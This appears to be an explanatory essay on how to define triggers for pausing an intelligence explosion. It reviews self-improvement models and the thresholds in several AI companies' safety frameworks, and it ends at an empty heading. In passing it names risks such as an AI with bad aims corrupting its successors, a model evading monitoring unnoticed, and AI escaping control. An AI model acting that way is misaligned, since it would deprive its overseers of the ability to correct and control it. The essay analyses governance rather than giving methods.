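# Defining the trigger point for pausing an intelligence explosion

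## What is a pause trigger, and what would it have to detect?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. Nobody knows whether one will happen. Many proposals for managing the risk would have AI developers pause once one starts. A pause trigger is the rule that would turn such a proposal into a commitment. It sets in advance what to measure, what result counts as the start, and who must then do what.

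The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and much of the case for a pause depends on that condition.

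AI can start contributing to its own development well before a machine outdoes every human, which is the point where a simple trigger based on Good's version would be set. Good expected an interim in which people and machines would work in close "symbiotic" partnership, and AI research has reached it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff at the AI developer first copied short snippets of code from chatbots and later used agents that wrote and edited entire files. The models they build this way help build the next ones.

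This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but people define the term differently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that runs without people. A promise to pause "when RSI begins" would have required a pause some time ago under the loosest definition, but may not require one under the strictest until AI research needs no human researchers.

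### What goes into AI progress

Research labor is the work of thinking up, coding and testing improvements, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Training compute is the computation that goes into the finished model. Algorithms are the methods, and economists measure their efficiency by how little training compute they need to reach a given capability level. By that measure, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

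Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that trains with four times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has raised its effective compute twelvefold. Each of these increases is close to a year's growth at recent rates.

In the feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI supplies more and better research labor, and that labor finds better algorithms. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. It calls an intelligence explosion a software explosion if the software loop is strong enough to drive it alone, an AI-technology explosion if it also needs the chip-technology loop, and a full-stack explosion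 if it needs all three.

The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach data centers, and a new chip factory takes years, so a full-stack explosion would give plenty of physical warning. A software explosion is the hardest case for a trigger to detect because it could run inside one company on chips it already owns.

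### When progress feeds itself

Better AI speeds up the loop by adding research labor, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

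Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Now suppose each takes only one and a half times as many. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and an infinite series of them would take 8 months in total, though physical limits would stop any real process first. Progress speeds up by itself if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

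Researchers put this in a single number, *r*, which counts how many times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the condition from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is research effort, λ describes how well the work of additional researchers adds up, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Since *r* is λ divided by β, that growth rate rises as A rises when *r* is above 1, stays constant when *r* is exactly 1, and falls when *r* is below 1.

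Most central estimates of *r* lie above 1, but all are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues cite a value of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and think it about 50% likely that software alone could sustain acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and in two of the three the 90% interval reaches below 1. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may be due to better hardware. They also rely on crude proxies for research effort, such as the number of people publishing in a field.

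All of this applies once AI has taken over the research, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself today, with people still in it. They estimate how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, research effort to AI capability, and capability to algorithmic efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the product of these three responses exceeds 1. They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The second must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, so one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, and they see signs that it is increasing. As they point out, diminishing returns and bottlenecks also mean that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

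Some experts think bottlenecks will prevent an explosion altogether. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where this was one of the main disagreements. One version of the argument borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, which holds that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly and the last tenth still took people as long as before, research would run only ten times faster. In another version, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

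Computing power is a third candidate. Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion is probably impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they have to.

The dispute is about whether the work AI cannot yet do differs in kind from the work it already does, or is simply the work it will automate next. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence as a passing phase. The METR researchers reviewed the proposed bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading, and it is enough reason to want a trigger even though it may never fire.

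### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has a measured quantity, a threshold, a measurement procedure, a decider and an action. A school's promise to call off outdoor sport "when it gets too hot" is incomplete because it lacks a threshold and a measurement procedure.

The school's promise needs five parts, and if any one is missing, the school could play every match of the summer without breaking it. The school first has to choose a quantity, because on a humid day the air temperature and a heat index that includes humidity can lead to different decisions. It needs a threshold, say 32°C, or the nurse and the coach can disagree in good faith. It also needs a measurement procedure, or one of them could read a thermometer in the shade at nine in the morning and the other could read one on the running track at two in the afternoon. Someone has to decide, and if that person is the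 coach whose team is in the final, parents may reasonably worry. Finally, the rule has to state what happens at 32°C and for how long, or the school could hold a meeting about the heat and let the match continue.

A pledge to pause when AI starts improving itself is vague. Some companies have written more specific thresholds, but there is no agreement on what to measure. It could be the speed of progress, the share of research that AI does, the research it can do unaided, or the computing power it uses. Much of the data exists only inside the companies, so checking whether a threshold has been crossed depends on access that outsiders mostly lack. The company developing the AI would naturally make that decision, but it is competing with others. "Pause" could also mean stopping the training of new models, their internal use for research, or only their public release.

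### Firing too early and firing too late

A trigger can fire too early or too late. It fires too early if it halts work when no explosion is beginning, for instance when progress jumped only because a company bought a great many chips. It fires too late if the acceleration is well under way before anyone has to act.

A trigger that fires early delays the technology's benefits. Chan and colleagues say faster progress could bring some benefits, including new medical cures, years sooner. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favored one. After one or two false alarms, the people who have to obey the trigger will also be more likely to dispute it.

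A trigger that fires too late would do more harm than one that fires too early, if the worst fears are right. Chan and colleagues describe capabilities growing faster than society can adapt, people losing both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults in systems they no longer build, and one state or company pulling so far ahead that the usual checks on power stop working. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. The same delay also does more harm as progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a trigger that fired three months late would allow about two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

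It is better to err on the side of pausing too early, because a developer can lift a pause but nobody can easily regain control of a system that has escaped. This doesn't settle how early the trigger should be, and a trigger set so low that it fires on ordinary progress will soon be abandoned.

### An onset with no visible edge

Choosing between the two errors would be easier if the explosion had a distinct starting point. There are good reasons to expect that it will not. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the onset with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists do for a disease:

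R = χa/σ

In this formula, *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1.

Nothing dramatic happens at the moment R passes 1. Close to that point, a small gain grows at a rate of roughly

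vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where *v* is the current pace of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. The rate is zero when R equals 1 and tiny just beyond it. For illustration, let vσ be 1 per year, the delay half a year and R 1.05. The gain then grows by about 3% a year, which would disappear in the noise of any present measure of AI capability. The loop would already be feeding itself and nobody could tell.

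In the model, adding staff and chips also speeds up progress without changing R, the measure of self-amplification, so a steep curve can be a false alarm. Burtsev also shows that laboratories that copy from one another can have a combined R above 1 while each is below 1 alone, so a trigger that monitors a single company would miss the onset. The model is deliberately minimal, and its scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. It explains why a smooth crossing is plausible, but only data from the companies could show whether one is happening.

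Ord reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Whether growth will run away depends on how progress responds to capability over the whole process, including the part that has not happened yet. Measurements over any limited stretch can therefore be evidence for or against an explosion, but they cannot confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. A trigger defined as the point where the curve bends upward could therefore fire on one scale but not the other.

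Self-sustaining acceleration may not be the right thing to detect, because a trigger that required proof of it would miss other periods of very rapid progress. In one of Forethought's fizzle scenarios, with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before it slows down. Ord likewise notes that a tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

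Someone has to decide where an intelligence explosion begins, and any choice will be partly arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues make this point about how fast progress must be to count as an explosion, and they decline to set a figure. They do suggest a start and an end for the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress, though they call these points arbitrary too. The shift begins when adding 1% more AI researchers speeds up progress by a tenth as much as adding 1% more human researchers, and ends when it speeds up progress by nine tenths as much. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report signs that an explosion is starting. In an endnote to that recommendation, they call a precise definition "tricky" and leave it to future work.

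## Which triggers have been written down so far?

AI developers have defined their own triggers, mostly in safety frameworks, which list the AI capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A few outside researchers have also proposed triggers. Most of these texts set a threshold for AI that does or speeds up AI research, but few commit anyone to a pause.

### Anthropic: replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

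Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do all of their work at four times the cost of employing them would therefore meet the threshold, but one that could do only nine tenths of the work would not, even if it cost almost nothing.

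"Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

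In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two normal years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it may not double progress. Anthropic also excludes the case in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same.

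The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, and "plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof for the cause. Both make the threshold easier to reach than a bare doubling. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on risk assessments and on any plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must give approval only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway.

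At this threshold, Anthropic mostly plans to add protections and disclose more, which it can do while development continues. It will run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

The policy commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both described in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

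Neither commitment applies when a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, but requires only stronger security in response. For dangerous biological or cyber capabilities at the High level, it also requires protection against misuse before release.

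An OpenAI model has already reached this level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched at the same time, as below High.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

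OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the clearest commitment to pause in the company texts on self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

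The main weakness is that OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism and adds that the framework gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that already beats people at narrow tasks. It also notes that outside evaluators tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

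OpenAI applies the same halt clause to cybersecurity, where a model has already reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on August 7 that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had also just experienced a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones.

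OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 determination. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. This suggests that a halt under this framework could be partial and last only weeks, although OpenAI was also responding to the incident, so this was not a clean test of the clause.

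The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would revise the document. The thresholds still seem to be in use, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a section on the evaluations for High self-improvement.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. Its highest level for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and may evade monitoring unnoticed. If too much risk remains after safeguards, OpenAI will not deploy the model.

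### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also covers both speed and ability. AI reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The automation level is less demanding than Anthropic's threshold in scope, since it requires the work of a single team rather than a whole research staff, but it is stricter on cost. The company responds with tighter security and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it widely in-house.

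In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons if it could not reduce the danger. The framework set no threshold for self-improvement, so the company would not have had to do anything if AI had taken over all of its AI research, as long as the resulting models stayed below that level.

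### Proposals from outside the companies

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) ties a pause directly to acceleration. Its author calls it a rough research note, but it is more specific than most company policies. Its measure of acceleration is software progress, which includes better training algorithms and better ways of using a finished model, but not additional computing power.

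The note sets the danger level at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. A company that used to halve its training compute requirements every twelve months would then halve them every four. After a year it would need only an eighth of the original compute, which the note compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without using more training compute. According to the note, AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks for progress to reach that speed.

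The pause comes earlier, at twice the 2020–2023 pace. A company would pause once it had made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. Measuring over 18 months makes a lucky run of discoveries less likely to trigger a pause. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough. If the cause is uncertain, the company should still pause while it investigates.

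This warning would be of little use if AI research sped up suddenly, because the pace could go from two to three times normal before anyone finished measuring it. The note therefore adds a test of what AI can do by itself. A company might choose ten research tasks and argue that an AI that cannot do five of them will not speed up progress much. If a model passes, the company pauses and can let a few employees try it in a controlled experiment. If the company then decides to resume, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would make it pause again.

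A company can avoid the pause if it already has strong protections. It would need security that could withstand attacks by a well-funded state and by its own AI, and enough control over its AI to keep a misaligned model from corrupting the development of later ones. An outside organization would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. The note only sketches these protections, so a company that wanted to continue could argue that it had them.

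*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Among other things, developers would watch for AI agents misusing the company's computing power and would quickly tell their government about any catastrophic risks. These are minimum precautions for development that continues.

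A proposal on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, would have a panel of experts decide when to pause and have developers promise in advance to pause for one month. Companies may find it easier to agree to a pause with a fixed end, but a month may be too short to solve whatever problem the pause reveals.

### How the thresholds compare

| Text | Measured quantity | Threshold | Decider | Action |
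|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Research work AI could do | All research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | More protection and outside review; delay only in two competitive situations |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Overall AI progress | 2x, plausibly due in large part to automation | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, High | Help that AI gives researchers | Like a mid-career engineer for each researcher | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Stronger security |
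| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or time per model generation | Superhuman research scientist, or 5x for several months | Same | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress, or research work AI can do | Substantial acceleration, or all the work of any AI research team | The company | Tighter security and a safety case |
| Forethought | Software progress, or research tasks AI can do | 2x, or enough tasks that 3x may be near | The company | Pause unless strong protections are in place |

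The multipliers in the table are on different scales. Anthropic and OpenAI count all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, but Forethought counts only software. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's 2x would then be about the same as Forethought's danger level of 3x.

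Forethought's pause would come sooner. If software progressed at twice its normal pace, algorithms would improve ninefold and effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace on Anthropic's scale.

The baselines differ too. Forethought compares the rate of progress with 2020–2023 and OpenAI compares it with 2024, while Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. That estimate gets harder as fewer people work without AI.

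### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a much broader promise. Under its original 2023 policy, the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, so for about sixteen months its promise also covered AI that speeds up AI development.

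The company ended that commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The current version explains that the total risk depends on all developers. If one of them paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It still recommends strict safety standards for the whole industry, ideally with third parties judging whether each developer meets them, but it will not promise to follow those standards alone.

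The argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't directly slow its rivals. But any developer in a competitive industry can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It also leaves out how a promise affects competitors. Forethought argues that a public limit on how fast a company will advance reassures other developers, who then feel less need to rush. A company that drops its limit removes that reassurance, which can make the race it fears more likely.

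A company could keep its promise and still protect itself against reckless competitors. Forethought allows an exception to its speed limit if keeping to it would leave a company behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only after rigorously confirming this and judging that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

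Anthropic's policy reverses OpenAI's burden of proof. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. When it does not know what its rivals are doing, it may therefore continue, whereas OpenAI's policy leaves the safeguards as they are. This seems to me the weakest part of Anthropic's change, because companies keep much of their research secret, so Anthropic will usually be uncertain about what its rivals are doing.

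A rule that bound all developers would answer Anthropic's objection, and OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits would change over time. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. One measure of progress would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

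In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way to say that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal would require evidence of safety before development went further. But OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

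## Should a trigger watch what AI can do or how fast it is improving?

Company policies contain two kinds of trigger. A level-based trigger fires when AI can do a specified task, such as the work of a whole research staff. A rate-based trigger fires when AI progress reaches a specified speed, such as twice the normal pace. A level-based trigger can give warning before progress speeds up, but a rate-based one depends on measurements that show a speedup only after it has been under way for some time.

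### Levels come early, but nobody knows which one matters

A developer can test whether a single model has reached a capability level before anyone uses it. For example, OpenAI flagged Astra's cyber capabilities before release and did not have to wait for a rise in cyberattacks.

A trigger based on capability level also leaves room for a safety margin. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and the next threshold, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing models was too immature to justify a precise number. Such a margin lasts less time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If the same growth took a fifth as long, the buffer would last about two months.

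The main problem is that nobody knows which level of capability starts the acceleration. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines levels by labor uplift, or how many times more research work people get done with AI than without. A "3x AI" is as useful to a company as having its employees run three times faster. This definition deliberately leaves out most differences between companies, such as how much computing power they have for experiments, but those differences also determine how much a given uplift speeds up progress. The post's rough guess is that a 3x AI would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast and a 10x AI 3.2 times as fast (range 2.8 to 4.6). The speedup from AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything is very unclear, according to the post.

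Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead starts from overall progress and infers the labor uplift. If overall progress doubles but computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, so labor uplift has to be larger, about four to nine times in a simple economic model. It also has to keep growing as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly ten today. A tenfold uplift therefore corresponds to a 2x speedup in Cotra's estimate and 3.2x in the other estimate, and a developer that set its trigger at that uplift would not know which speedup to expect.

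A trigger set at too high a capability level misses the early part of the acceleration. METR (2026) raised this objection in May to Anthropic's February risk report, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Yet *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), citing the system card for Anthropic's newest released model, reports that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

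A capability level can also measure the wrong ability. One comment on *A breakdown of AI capability levels* describes a hypothetical AI that is not especially good at ordinary research work but excels at mass-producing training environments for other models. That ability might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and a test of ordinary research tasks would miss it.

### Rates are direct, but they lag

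A trigger based on the rate of improvement measures the acceleration itself, so nobody has to guess which ability matters. But a developer can only measure speed over a period, and if progress is accelerating, the slower months at the start pull the average below the current speed.

Suppose the speed of progress doubles every D months and the developer averages it over the last W months. Adding up the speed over that window and dividing by its length gives

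average = current speed × (1 − 2^(−W/D)) / ((W/D) × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. As an illustration, let the speed double every 6 months and the window be 12 months. The speed a year ago was then a quarter of today's, and the average is 54% of today's. When the average reaches 2x, the current speed is already about 3.7x, and it passed 2x more than five months earlier.

The current speed at the moment the average reaches 2x depends on both numbers:

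| Speed doubles every | 6-month window | 12-month window | 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7x | 5.9x | 8.4x |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 12 months | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x |

With a 12-month window, the trigger is about five months late in every row. The rows differ because a shorter doubling time makes progress speed up more during those five months. The formula assumes the speed has been doubling throughout the window. If the speed instead held steady at 1x and then began doubling every three months, the two highest figures would fall to about 5.5x and 7.1x.

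These numbers create a problem for Forethought's plan to pause at 2x, before the danger level of 3x. If the speed doubles in less than about 14 months, it will pass 3x before the 18-month test fires, so that test can be too late even when acceleration is fairly gradual. The six-month version fires before 3x as long as doubling takes at least five months. Forethought also suggests measuring every two months, which could add up to two months of delay.

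An average also doesn't show whether the speed is still rising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, averaged over the year from October 2025 to October 2026. The pace could have jumped to 1.9x at the start of that year and stayed there, or it could have doubled every six months and reached about 3.5x by the end.

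A shorter window reduces the delay but makes the measurement noisier. If a developer tests models at regular intervals and the errors are independent, halving the window makes the error in the fitted trend almost three times as large. Even with a full year of data, METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5x to 2.8x. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. A developer with a 2x threshold could not have told from these data whether it had been crossed, and a six-month window would have made the estimate even less certain.

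Measurements lag further because developers test finished models, which reflect research from months before. If this adds a three-month delay and the speed doubles every six months, the 3.7x in the example becomes 5.2x for the research under way today. According to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing of November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

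### Does OpenAI's fivefold rule let three years pass?

OpenAI's lagging indicator for the Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that this allows about three years of progress before OpenAI has to halt.

The critique takes "several" to mean six months and assumes the speed stays at exactly 5x once it gets there. Six months at 5x is 30 months, or two and a half years, of progress at the 2024 rate. The missing half-year of progress could only come from the climb from 1x to 5x, and the critique does not state how long that takes.

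If the speed doubled every six months, the climb would last about 14 months and bring 35 months' worth of progress. The six months at 5x would add another 30, for a total of more than five years of progress. If the speed doubled every three months, the total would be almost four years. The total is close to three years only if the speed doubles about once a month. The critique's figure is therefore too high if it counts only the sustained period, and probably too low if it includes the climb. Some of this progress would also have happened without any acceleration, including 6 of the 30 months' worth made at 5x.

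The result depends heavily on what "several" means. If it means three months, the sustained period allows 15 months of progress instead of 30. But assuming the speed stays at 5x is generous to OpenAI, as noted in the critique. If the speed kept doubling every six months after reaching 5x, the next six months would bring about 43 months of progress.

OpenAI could also halt earlier because of its leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist. The critique dismisses this indicator because AI that outperforms the best human researchers is already too late a sign. It could even come after the lagging indicator, a 5x speedup. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* guesses that AI as capable as a median engineer at a top AI company would speed up progress about 3.2 times, and that AI that beats the top experts would speed it up perhaps 15 times. A 5x speedup lies between the two.

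The criticism's main point is right, though its figure is imprecise. At OpenAI's example pace of one generation every four weeks, six months would bring six new generations, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3. OpenAI could reduce the damage by pausing when the fivefold pace first appeared, spending the several months checking whether it was real, and resuming if it was not.

The critique favors a trigger based on what AI can do. It proposes halting development when AI reaches a time horizon of two months, meaning that it can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The critique acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and nobody has shown that runaway progress begins at that point.

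### The case for lagging indicators

A developer that has to halt its main business will look hard for flaws in the evidence, and leading indicators often have many. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

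Lagging indicators are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone with access to released models can test them and compare the trend with earlier years. METR could publish its estimate from benchmark scores in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the public has to be able to verify a trigger, the trigger may have to rely mostly on lagging evidence.

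Rate-based triggers also cause fewer false alarms about acceleration. A model may pass every research test without speeding up progress much, for instance because the company has too little computing power to try its ideas. A rate-based trigger would correctly not fire in that case. It would also detect a speedup that came from an ability nobody had thought to test.

A high threshold makes the evidence harder to dispute. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so both sides of an argument about a 2x threshold could cite it. With the same relative error, an estimate of 5x would have an interval of about 4 to 7, far above the normal pace. The critique of OpenAI seems to overstate the problem when it suggests that measurement error might hide a fivefold speedup. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, whose interval for the pace of algorithmic progress spans a factor of about three.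 That is less than five, and errors that affect the two periods being compared equally would cancel out. The critique's stronger point is that many recent gains come from training after the main run, and researchers measure those gains less precisely.

Waiting for lagging indicators to provide certainty is risky because the danger grows as the evidence gets clearer. These indicators are better evidence for extending a pause than for starting one.

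### Using a level and a rate together

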